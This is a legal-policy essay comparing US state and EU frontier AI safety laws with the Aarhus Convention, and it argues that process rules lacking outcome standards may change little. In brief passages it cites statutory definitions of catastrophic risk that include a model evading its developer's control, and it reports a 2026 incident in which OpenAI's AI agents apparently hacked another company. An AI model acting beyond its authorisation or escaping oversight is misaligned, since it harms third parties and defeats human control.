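# Process Rules Without Safety Outcomes: Frontier AI Law and the Aarhus Convention

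## Process rules, outcome rules and the laws in question

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union enacted the first in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026. The laws address dangers as severe as biological weapons and AI systems that escape control, mostly by requiring companies to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and report certain accidents. They largely let each company decide how safe its model has to be.

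Like frontier AI law, the Aarhus Convention of 1998, a treaty on environmental procedure, set required steps without specifying results. Critics called it vague, weak and open to many readings. Writers on the two subjects have mostly worked separately, so any comparison has to draw on both literatures.

### One hazard, three kinds of rule

An AI model might be good enough at biology to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A legislature could deal with this hazard in several ways.

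A process rule is a legal duty to carry out and document certain steps, whatever the result. For the pathogen, such a rule might require the developer, before release, to test whether the model helps novices, write down what test result would lead it to add safeguards, publish that plan and keep to it. A company that skips the test or hides the plan breaks the rule, but one that takes all the steps complies even if the model it releases turns out to be dangerous.

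An outcome rule is a legal duty to reach, or stay within, a stated result. For frontier AI, such a rule might prohibit developers from releasing a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of making a listed pathogen, compared with using only a search engine (the threshold is invented for illustration). A company whose model exceeds this limit has broken the rule even if it tested the model for a year, and a careless company complies if its model happens to be bad at biology.

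A technical rule is a legal duty to use a named measure or design. For example, a law might require developers to remove listed virology papers from the training data or run a particular filter over the model's answers. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

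Each kind of rule requires different knowledge to write. An outcome rule needs a way to measure how much a model helps a novice, and a figure that someone is willing to defend. For a technical rule, officials have to know which filter works and keep that knowledge current as models change. A process rule needs only an inspector who can tell whether the plan exists and whether the company followed it. Process rules are therefore by far the easiest to write when officials know little, but a company can comply fully with a bad plan.

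Actual statutes mix process and outcome rules. California's new law does not prescribe standards or methods for a company's safety plan, but, as Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, a company must follow the methods it sets out. A company that wrote the doubling figure into its plan and promised not to release a model above it would have set itself something close to an outcome rule, though the law does not require it to do so.

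### The Aarhus Convention

The Convention takes its everyday name from the Danish city of Aarhus, where governments signed it on 25 June 1998 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. It entered into force on 30 October 2001. By April 2023 it had 49 parties: the European Union and 48 states, all of them in Europe and Central Asia except Guinea-Bissau. It gives members of the public rights to obtain environmental information from public authorities, to take part in environmental decisions, and to seek review when an authority breaks the rules. A factory's neighbours can ask the authorities for emissions data and comment on a permit, but the Convention sets no limit on the emissions. Scholars therefore call it a proceduralisation of environmental law, meaning a shift from prescribing results to prescribing the procedures by which officials reach decisions. Unlike the AI laws,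 which bind private firms, the Convention binds only public authorities.

### The four AI laws

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the original training and later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

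The law places most of its burden on large developers. Only they must write and publish a safety framework, which explains how a company finds, measures and reduces severe risks from its models. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, which are serious events defined in the law. Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general alone can recover.

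The number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold is hard to establish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts it at zero, which looks wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above the threshold in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), with around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outsiders' estimates, and the number has probably grown since. California's legislators foresaw some of this difficulty and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must also consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

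SB 53 is in force, but California is still working out how to implement it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices now will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad. The state's attorney general is already backing a new bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection is close to the complaint that critics made about Aarhus. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), answer her objection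 by aligning the Act with California's. A company in New York now has a detailed list of subjects to write about, but still no stated level of safety to meet.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds as California's law and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the June 2025 version, according to Brookings. As of early December 2026, the Act is not yet in force. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

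Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its new feature as the requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The thresholds are again 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower requirements apply from 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements apply from 1 January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the framework section and on the state of its internal controls. The auditor does not have to report on whether the model is safe, so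 the audit requirement is itself a process rule that checks compliance with other process rules.

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, with no revenue test. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. On Epoch AI's May count, the heaviest duties covered about eighteen models, while the state laws covered three. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded, with no detail on how to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice provides that detail.

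The state laws are less secure than the European one. According to CSIS, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override them. Congress has not passed such a law. If it does, SB 53, by its own terms, will not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

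The three states share a definition of catastrophic risk, almost word for word. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that something a developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

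- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The exclusions cover risk from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, risk from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

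The pathogen fits under the first heading if enough people would die or fall seriously ill. In these statutes, the thresholds of fifty casualties and a billion dollars define the subject a company has to write about, and are not outcome rules. Nothing in SB 53 forbids a company to release a model that carries a catastrophic risk. It also sets no figure for how probable a harm must be before the risk is "material". Because the harm must come from a single incident, damage that builds up through thousands of small incidents falls outside the definition, however large the total. The European rules are broader and cover disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

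### Why legislators chose procedure

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but its reasoning points fairly clearly towards process rules.

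The report argues, roughly, that frontier AI could bring great benefits and also severe, perhaps irreversible harms, and that experts disagree about how probable the harms are. The science that might settle the disagreement is immature, and there is not yet a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have no common norms for sharing it. The report therefore recommends "evidence-generating policy", in which the state gets companies to publish what they do, protects whistleblowers, makes room for outside evaluators, collects incident reports, and adjusts the law's thresholds as it learns. The report calls this attitude "trust but verify".

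The pathogen example shows why this argument is appealing. If nobody can reliably measure how much a model helps a novice, a doubling rule makes a guess legally binding. It might block harmless models or allow dangerous ones, and officials could not easily tell which. According to CSIS, European legislators reasoned similarly and chose broad duties and a flexible code because generative AI was so new.

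SB 53 followed the report closely. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the expanded bill as building on the report in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published in July 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. In their findings, the legislators declare an intent to create more transparency but concede that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

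The evidence argument is a good reason not to have written a numerical outcome rule in 2025. It explains less well why so little of the verification in "trust but verify" became law. Bommasani and colleagues wanted robust ways to check companies' safety claims independently. California's legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before final passage. CSIS reads this and a similar retreat in New York as a sign of how fragile such measures are when industry opposes them. In its survey, the most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. A shortage of votes therefore probably explains part of what the official account attributes to a shortage of evidence.

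The report warns that early policy choices can create lasting path dependencies. It offers this as a reason to act early, but the warning also applies to process rules, which creates a tension within the report. A law designed to gather evidence for a stricter one may stay as it is, especially once companies have built their compliance departments around it.

### Two separate questions

The comparison with Aarhus raises two questions. The first is whether the AI laws share the Convention's weakness of imposing duties so open-ended that almost any conduct can satisfy them. The second is how much the laws change what developers do.

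A vague law can still change behaviour if a regulator or a court gives its words a meaning. A precise one can change very little if it requires what companies were already doing, and there is some reason to suspect this of SB 53. The legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. Brookings reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, endorsed the final bill and noted that its requirements largely matched what the company already did. But a company could drop a voluntary promise whenever it liked, and it can now face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it breaks a legal duty. Whether that matters depends partly on what the duties cover. An early test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53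 did not cover the incident.

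## What the Aarhus Convention requires and why critics called it vague

The main provisions of the Aarhus Convention are in its first nine articles. Articles 1 to 3 set out its purpose, definitions and general duties. Articles 4 to 9 create rights to information, participation and access to justice, which lawyers call the three pillars. Critics called the treaty vague, and parts of it are. The vague terms mostly affect how much a government must disclose, how seriously it must take the public's comments and who can go to court. Other provisions are quite exact, such as the rule that an authority normally has one month to answer a request for information.

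### The right to an adequate environment

The official English text of Article 1, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), states that each party "shall guarantee" the three procedural rights. The stated purpose is to help protect everyone's right, now and in the future, to an environment that is "adequate" for their health and well-being. This wording guarantees the procedures and gives the right to an adequate environment as the reason for them. The treaty never defines "adequate".

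The United Kingdom attached a declaration to rule out any more generous reading. The British government understands the right to an adequate environment to express "an aspiration which motivated the negotiation of this Convention", and considers the procedural rights the only legal ones. That is probably the natural reading of Article 1 taken alone. But a lawyer who wanted to give the right some force would start with the preamble, where the parties recognise that every person has this right and add that citizens need information, participation and access to justice to assert it.

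### Information on request

Suppose a company runs a pig farm outside a village, and a resident wants to know how much ammonia the farm releases. Under Article 4, she can ask the local authority for its data without explaining why. The authority must answer as soon as possible and within a month, or within two if the request is large and complicated. If it refuses her written request, it must do so in writing, give its reasons and tell her how to appeal.

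The grounds for refusal are looser. The authority can reject a request that is "manifestly unreasonable", and it can withhold material whose release would harm any of eight interests, including national defence, commercial confidentiality, intellectual property and personal data. It must interpret these eight grounds narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. It cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold emissions data relevant to protecting the environment. It may charge the resident a "reasonable amount", but the treaty gives no figure.

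Article 5 sets out what environmental information authorities must collect and publish without being asked. They must keep it up to date, warn people immediately of an imminent threat, and publish a national report on the state of the environment every three or four years. But governments need only "encourage" companies and other operators with a significant environmental impact to inform the public about it, "where appropriate" through voluntary schemes such as eco-labels.

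Article 4 also qualifies the duty to make information available: authorities must do so "within the framework of national legislation". Versions of this phrase recur in Articles 5, 6 and 9. If the resident's country has a statute that keeps farm inspection records secret for ten years, her right to see them depends on how the phrase is read. On one reading, national law settles only procedure, such as which office handles her request and where she appeals. The treaty sets the permitted reasons for refusal, so the ten-year rule breaches it. On another reading, national law also settles how far her right extends, so she is entitled only to what the statute releases and the ten-year rule is consistent with the treaty.

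On the first reading, the Convention can force a country to change its law, while on the second it mostly obliges the country to follow the law it already has. The first reading seems better, though no sentence in the Convention settles the matter. There would be little point in listing grounds for refusal, and requiring that they be interpreted narrowly, if any legislature could add its own. Article 3 also obliges each party to pass whatever laws the Convention requires.

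### Participation and access to justice

Article 6 applies when an authority decides whether to permit an activity listed in an annex. Many of these activities are defined by exact thresholds. Examples are power stations with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more, landfills that receive more than 10 tons a day, and farms with more than 2,000 production pigs. Like the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American AI laws, these thresholds determine which projects fall under the duty but don't define what a good decision would be.

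If a company applies to build a farm for 3,000 pigs, the authority has to inform the people concerned early, while all options are open. They can see a description of the site, the expected emissions, the measures to reduce them, the main alternatives the company studied and a non-technical summary. The public can comment in writing or at a hearing. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome of the participation when it decides, and must publish its decision with reasons. An official who reads two hundred objections, summarises them fairly and approves the farm unchanged has arguably taken due account of them, and so has one who halves the number of pigs.

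The duty to involve the public is weaker for broader decisions. For plans and programmes, Article 7 requires "appropriate practical and/or other provisions" for participation. For policies, governments need only "endeavour" to offer opportunities to participate, "to the extent appropriate". For general regulations, Article 8 requires them to "strive to promote" participation. A regulation on ammonia might affect every pig farm in the country, yet the resident has a weaker claim to be heard on it than on the farm next door.

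Article 9 lets people enforce these rights. Someone whose request for information fails can go to a court or another independent body. People with a sufficient interest in a permit, or whose rights it impairs, can challenge its legality on substance as well as procedure, and environmental groups that meet national requirements automatically qualify. Article 9(3) goes furthest, letting members of the public who meet "the criteria, if any, laid down in" national law challenge private persons and public authorities that break national environmental law. If the pig farm exceeds a legal limit on ammonia, the resident may be able to act against the farm itself. The procedures must be "fair, equitable, timely and not prohibitively expensive", but the Convention again gives no figure.

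In at least one place the drafters were vague on purpose. Article 6 extends public participation to the release of genetically modified organisms only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". According to *Information Disclosure and Environmental Rights* (Mason, 2010), they left the clause loose because governments were still arguing over a separate biosafety treaty. The parties agreed on a more precise text in 2005, but it did not have enough ratifications to come into force until April 2025.

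### What the critics wrote

The Convention is usually criticised as "vague, weak and open to multiple interpretations". That wording is a paraphrase from an encyclopedia entry, which cites page 100 of *The Usual Suspects* (2003), an article by the legal scholars Maria Lee and Carolyn Abbot, but does not present the words as a quotation. Other scholars attribute narrower points to Lee and Abbot. Mason cites them for the early expectation that phrases such as "within the framework of national legislation" would cause difficulties because they are ambiguous. Squintani and Perlaviciute (2020), in *Access to Public Participation*, report their warning that a small number of participants, even if larger than before, might settle important decisions. The complaint about ambiguity can therefore safely be attributed to Lee and Abbot, but "weak" may be the encyclopedia's interpretation.

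In 2008, Aarti Gupta, a scholar of environmental governance, classed the Convention's approach as "governance by disclosure", her term for rules that rely on due process and on the power that information gives people. She objected that scholars tended to assume that transparency makes government more accountable and effective, when they ought to examine whether and how it does. The same encyclopedia entry also attributes to her the concern that work on procedures uses up time and resources that could go into defining outcomes.

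Michael Mason of the London School of Economics made the most detailed criticism. He argued that the Convention gives states too much discretion, leaves out private companies, and connects its procedural rights only loosely to the right in Article 1.

Some governments attached their own interpretations of their discretion under the treaty before it bound them. In the declarations in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office volume, France promised to release relevant information while protecting industrial and commercial secrets in line with established French practice. Finland declared that each country decides at which stage of a long approval process the public can go to court. Germany said on signing that it assumed the treaty would not hinder deregulation and faster procedures.

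Governments continued to interpret the treaty differently after it came into force. A private company counts as a "public authority" if it provides public services relating to the environment under the control of a public body. The treaty does not define how much control is enough, so it is unclear whether a water company qualifies if a regulator sets its prices but does not run it. Mason (2014), in *So far but no further*, reports that the United Kingdom used a narrow definition to exempt its private water and sewage companies, while Ireland defined public authorities more broadly. Whether a person could demand information from the local water supplier therefore depended partly on how their government interpreted the treaty. Ebbesson (2011), in *Public Participation and Privatisation in Environmental Matters*, warned more generally that privatisation could significantly affect the scope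 of the public's rights.

Mason also cites the European Union's 2003 directive on participation, which limited the right to participate to people whom a decision affects or who have an interest in it. He reads the Convention as giving that right to any member of the public. The Convention's wording is partly responsible for the difference, since Article 6 requires notice to "the public concerned" but opens the comment procedure to "the public". Mason accepts that it was sensible to give countries some discretion because their legal systems varied so much. He found that this discretion caused the most trouble in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, where some administrations had a long habit of secrecy. Countries can also use their discretion to grant stronger rights, because the Convention sets a minimum. Norway, for example, lets the public demand environmental information directly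 from companies.

Norway's rule addresses Mason's complaint about private companies, and in 2008 Norway proposed giving the public in every member country the same right. The European Union vetoed the proposal. A public authority can also withhold information on grounds of commercial confidentiality. According to Mason, the European Ombudsman censured the European Commission in March 2010 for refusing on those grounds to show an environmental group the Commission's correspondence with a German carmaker about vehicle emissions. Mason attributes the exemption of companies to market-liberal ideas, which were spreading through Eastern Europe as governments negotiated the treaty. Another, simpler explanation is that governments as different as those of Norway and Turkmenistan may have found it easier to agree on rules for officials than on rules for industry.

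To support his complaint about the right in Article 1, Mason reviewed the 37 national reports that the secretariat had received by the end of 2008. Parties file these reports periodically on a template that includes a question about how their implementation of the Convention contributes to protecting the right to an adequate environment. Thirteen reports left the question unanswered, and Mason found most of the other answers cursory and vague. In the fuller answers, countries including Georgia, Slovenia and Ukraine tended to argue that procedural rights help by empowering civil society.

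When the secretariat asked governments how the procedures served their stated purpose, about a third gave no answer. This count is poor evidence about the environment, since an official may simply have run out of time, and the air in that country could still have been getting cleaner. It is better evidence about the treaty, because Mason records no consequence for the governments that did not answer. He concluded that without substantive standards, people end up measuring authorities against "procedural check-lists". By 2014 he took the stronger view that governments' merely symbolic treatment of Article 1 suggests that the procedural rights "require no substantive outcomes".

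Squintani and Perlaviciute argue that a similar problem arises in individual decisions, where participation can become a box-ticking exercise and officials complete every required step without producing a better or more acceptable decision. In their view, the main problem lies less in the legal text than in how officials apply it, even when their application is allegedly correct. If they are right, redrafting the Convention is unlikely to solve the main problem, though they add that the legal framework can also be an obstacle.

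Critics also worry about who takes part. Many studies find that education, gender, ethnicity and age affect who participates in politics. Squintani coined the term "Aarhus Paradox" for the possibility that more participation makes decisions less democratic, because those who already have access and expertise gain further influence. Derek Bell had raised the problem of unequal resources in 2004. Ordinary citizens often lack the resources to participate effectively, so they depend on large environmental organisations that may or may not represent them well, and environmental protection may end up uneven. Mason (2008) pointed out in *Transparency for whom* that disclosing more information may still leave access to it unequal. Some people act outside the official procedures. Lee and Armeni (2025), in *Participation and Protest Across Civic Space*, place formal consultation and criminalised street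 protest on one continuum, and argue that law partly creates participation and also constrains it.

### What can be said for the Convention

The Convention did not need to set environmental standards, because other laws already did. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, describes the treaty's requirements as minimum procedural standards, which the EU has carried into its laws on environmental impact assessment and industrial permits (EEB, 2025). A permit can limit what a farm or factory releases, and the Convention helps people find out about a breach and challenge it under Article 9(3). On this view, the treaty's lack of emission limits is not a flaw, because its role is to help people enforce limits set elsewhere.

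This is a good reply, but it depends on Article 9(3), one of the treaty's least settled clauses. When the European Community joined in 2005, it declared that its laws did not "cover fully" the obligations under that article, and left most of them to its member states. More than fifteen years later, according to Bechtel's *Access to justice on EU level* (2021), EU law still gave the public very limited ways to challenge breaches of environmental law by EU institutions. What counts as environmental law is also open to argument. The *Written Case of the Respondents*, by HM Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade in an appeal to the UK Supreme Court, concerns whether a challenge to customs rules for Australian imports comes under "national law relating to the environment".

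The reply also works much less well for the American AI laws. The Aarhus procedures build on decades of limits on particular pollutants from particular kinds of plant. The state AI laws have no such limits to build on, so a member of the public who learned from a company's safety framework that its model was dangerous would often have no standard to enforce.

Supporters can also point to the number of countries that joined. According to Mason, the treaty's architects thought that governments with such different institutions needed room for interpretation if the treaty was to work in practice. The Convention had six more parties in April 2023 than in October 2009, and every EU member state is a party, including Germany, which had signed with evident reluctance. How much the flexibility contributed to this membership is a guess, and wide membership is worth less if governments have joined with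 different understandings of their obligations. Still, an open term can acquire a firmer meaning after a country has joined. An independent Compliance Committee has been interpreting the treaty's terms since 2004, in findings that EEB (2026) has collected in a digest.

The parties also extended the treaty. Article 5 required governments to "take steps to establish progressively" a system of pollution registers, one of the Convention's weakest duties. In 2003 the parties developed this duty into the Kyiv Protocol on Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers, which came into force in October 2009. Each country in the Protocol must keep a public register with yearly figures for individual facilities and pollutants. Governments have to make companies report the data, so the Protocol indirectly regulates private firms.

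The Protocol only partly answers the complaint about private companies. As Mason notes, companies still control how they generate the raw data. The Protocol is also a process rule, since a factory that accurately reports a very large release has met its reporting duty. It took eleven years from the signing of the Convention to get that far. In 2014, Mason credited the Convention with making public authorities significantly more transparent and giving citizens' groups a major role in holding governments to their obligations, but he thought it had not reached the private companies responsible for major environmental harm.

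### Four predictions for AI law

Mason's complaint about private firms does not apply to the AI laws, because those laws bind companies directly. His complaint about discretion may apply more strongly. A government that interprets its Aarhus duties narrowly avoids some work and embarrassment, but an AI company that does the same with its own duties may save money or release a profitable model sooner.

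The rest of the criticism yields four predictions about frontier AI law, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

1. Duty-holders will read the same duty differently. Two companies whose models might help a novice make a pathogen will publish noticeably different tests, and different results at which they would add safeguards or stop. If their safety frameworks come to agree on these points, the prediction fails.
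2. Officials will judge compliance by checklist. They will ask whether a framework exists and covers the subjects on the statutory list, and seldom whether it would catch a dangerous model. A regulator that rejected a complete but poor framework would be evidence against this.
3. The stated aim will have little legal effect. Legislators passed these laws to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a company that has taken the required steps will rarely face a penalty because the risk from its model remains high.
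4. Participation will favour those with resources. Where officials invite comments or complaints, companies and a few well-funded organisations will supply most of them, and people without money or technical knowledge will seldom affect the result.

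## How the Convention's open terms were given meaning

A Spanish authority once charged €2.05 for each photocopied page of environmental information, although the Convention allows only a "reasonable amount". The Compliance Committee, the independent body that examines complaints that a state has breached the treaty, found the charge unreasonable. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, later ruled that a charge must not be so high that it deters people from asking for information. Officials who set copying fees still have no figure to follow, but the two rulings give them much more guidance than the word "reasonable" alone. Both rulings appear in Ryall's *The Aarhus Convention* (2019), a study of how the treaty's standards developed. Ryall was then the Committee's vice-chair and later became its chair, so her favourable view of its work is an insider's.

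### The Compliance Committee

Article 15 required the parties to set up "optional arrangements of a non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative nature" for reviewing compliance. They created the Compliance Committee at their first meeting, in Lucca in October 2002, and its rules are in UNECE's *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004). Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and both states and environmental organisations can nominate candidates. The Committee began with eight members and later grew to nine.

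A state can complain about another state or report its own difficulties in complying, and the treaty's secretariat can refer a suspected breach, but nearly all cases come from the public. By the time Ryall wrote, members of the public had sent more than 150 complaints, governments had made three submissions, and the secretariat had made no referrals.

Suppose the pig farm's neighbour asks for the ammonia data, the authority refuses, and her country's courts take years to hear her appeal. She can write to the Committee with her evidence, and she does not have to show that the farm has harmed her. The Committee will reject an anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable complaint, but it will keep her name secret if she fears reprisals. It also considers whether she could have used her country's courts, unless they are unreasonably slow or plainly ineffective. Her government has up to five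 months to reply. Both sides can join the Committee's discussions and comment on its draft findings, but neither takes part in writing them. The Committee then publishes the final version, normally with recommendations if it has found a breach.

The findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, where the member governments now gather every four years. The Meeting can advise the government concerned, ask it for a timetable of reforms, declare it in breach, caution it or suspend its special rights under the treaty. Veit Koester, a former chair of the Committee, called the procedure "a forward-looking mechanism, not a redress mechanism". The Meeting cannot fine the government, and the neighbour gets no compensation.

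The findings are not binding by themselves. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties on a treaty's meaning. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that the Meeting's endorsement of a finding represents a consensus of the member states on how to read the clause. Up to 2019, the Meeting had endorsed every finding of non-compliance by an individual party except one. Ryall wrote that the vast majority of parties tried diligently to carry out the recommendations, though often slowly.

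Because the Committee publishes its reasons, a ruling on one country is useful in others. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2004-2014)* (Andrusevych and Kern, 2016) prints the treaty clause by clause, with the Committee's interpretations under each. An early ruling, on Belgium, concerned the words "the criteria, if any, laid down in" national law, which determine who can go to court under Article 9(3). In a passage quoted in *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, a study of the EU's response to the Convention, the Committee accepted that countries need not let everyone sue over everything, but ruled that they must not use these words as an excuse for criteria so strict that almost no environmental organisation can bring a case.

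### From "not prohibitively expensive" to £5,000

In the UK, the loser of a court case normally pays the winner's legal costs. People who wanted to challenge a permit often could not find out in advance how much they would owe if they lost. When a residents' association lost its challenge to the expansion of Belfast City Airport, the court ordered it to pay £39,454. In 2010 the Committee found that this breached Article 9(4), which requires procedures to be fair and "not prohibitively expensive". It said that "fair" means fair to the person bringing the case, and that a court deciding who pays must also consider whether the loser was acting in the public interest.

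The environmental law charity ClientEarth, the Marine Conservation Society and a private individual brought a second complaint, over a licence to dispose of dredged material at sea. This time the Committee examined the costs system as a whole. It objected that judges had wide discretion and no clear, binding rule required them to keep costs affordable, so people could not know how much they risked having to pay. It did not object to the loser-pays rule itself.

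The EU's Court of Justice also interpreted the Convention's ban on prohibitive costs. The Convention is part of EU law, and EU directives on environmental assessment and industrial pollution repeat the ban. In 2009 the court ruled against Ireland, where judges could choose not to make a losing claimant pay the other side's costs, because a discretionary practice did not give enough legal certainty.

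In *Edwards*, the UK Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how a judge should decide whether costs are prohibitive. The Court of Justice answered in 2013 that costs must neither exceed the claimant's means nor be objectively unreasonable. An order for £200,000 could therefore be unlawful even against a millionaire. A judge may also consider the claimant's chances of success, what is at stake for her and for the environment, how complex the law is, and whether the claim is frivolous. A government cannot defend its costs rules merely by showing that the claimant sued anyway. The same test applies on appeal.

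The European Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, had meanwhile brought its own case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-530/11). In 2014 the court agreed that UK law did not impose the costs requirement on judges clearly and precisely enough.

The government had already changed the rules while that case was pending. *Judicial review procedures and access to environmental justice* (Outhwaite, 2014) reports that new caps took effect on 1 April 2013 for judicial review, the procedure for challenging the legality of a public authority's decision. An individual who lost an Aarhus case would pay at most £5,000 of the other side's costs, and an organisation at most £10,000. Within five years of the 2008 complaints, claimants therefore had a specific figure, where the Convention says only that procedures must not be "prohibitively expensive". The Committee was only partly responsible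 for this change, since the Commission was suing and a review of civil litigation costs by Lord Justice Jackson had also recommended changes to comply with the Convention.

The Committee and the court supplied a test for whether costs are prohibitive, and the British government set the cap, but costs within the cap do not always pass the test. In a complaint made in 2012, the Committee found that a costs order of £8,000 against Greenpeace, which is less than the £10,000 cap for organisations, was prohibitive in the circumstances. In a Danish case, it found a fee of about €400 prohibitive for environmental organisations that wanted to appeal to an administrative board. A costs order within the cap might therefore still breach the Convention if the claimant has very little money.

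The new rules also capped the legal costs a winning claimant could recover from the public authority at £35,000. A claimant whose lawyers charged £60,000 could win and still owe them £25,000. Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice, warned in 2013 that caps of this kind can discourage people from suing and can give the authority a reason to widen the dispute and run up the claimant's bill. In Ireland, two environmental groups are now challenging new caps on costs in successful cases (The Irish Times, *Environmental groups take challenge to legal costs caps in successful cases*, 2026).

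Another, longer-lasting gap is that the 2013 caps covered judicial review but not private nuisance, the claim that the pig farm's neighbour would bring against the farm itself over the smell. Two complaints about this reached the Committee in 2013, and it again found no clear, binding rule to keep costs down. The Meetings of the Parties in 2017 and 2021 both recorded the problem. In February 2026 the barristers' chambers No5 (2026) still listed it among the costs findings that the UK had not met.

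### The EU's own courts

The EU had a similar problem with access to its own courts. Under the EU treaties, people can usually challenge an EU measure that is not addressed to them only if it concerns them "individually". The Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean they must belong to a closed group that was identifiable when the EU adopted the measure. Environmental harm usually affects far too many people for anyone to qualify.

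The EU's Aarhus Regulation of 2006 offered a partial substitute. It let environmental organisations ask an EU institution to review its own decision, then challenge the reply in court. But the procedure covered only measures of "individual scope", such as permission to market a particular genetically modified product. It did not cover the extension of the EU-wide approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. Between June 2007 and December 2020, the Commission found around 80% of requests wholly or partly inadmissible, more than half of them because the measure was not of individual scope.

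ClientEarth complained to the Committee in 2008, and the dispute took thirteen years.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 2008 | |
| First findings: a breach if the courts did not change course and no other procedure made up for it | 2011 | about 3 years |
| Final findings: the EU is in breach | March 2017 | about 6 years |
| Meeting of the Parties fails to agree on endorsement | September 2017 | 6 months |
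| Commission proposes to amend the Regulation | October 2020 | about 3 years |
| Amendment takes effect and the Meeting endorses the findings | October 2021 | 1 year |

In 2017 the EU wanted the other parties to "take note of" the findings without endorsing them, and to delete every reference to the Court of Justice. The Commission argued, correctly, that it could not tell judges how to interpret the EU treaties, but the EU's lawmakers could still change the Regulation. The other governments had little leverage because the Meeting normally decides by consensus, or in exceptional cases by a three-quarters majority, and the EU's member states have 27 of the 48 votes. The Meeting postponed its decision for four years.

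The Committee still influenced the amendment. The Commission's draft would have excluded from review measures that needed further implementation by the EU or national governments. The Committee criticised this exception in its advice, and the final text did not include it in that form. Organisations can now request review of measures of general scope. Since April 2023, other members of the public can too, if they show a particular effect on their rights or gather 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each.

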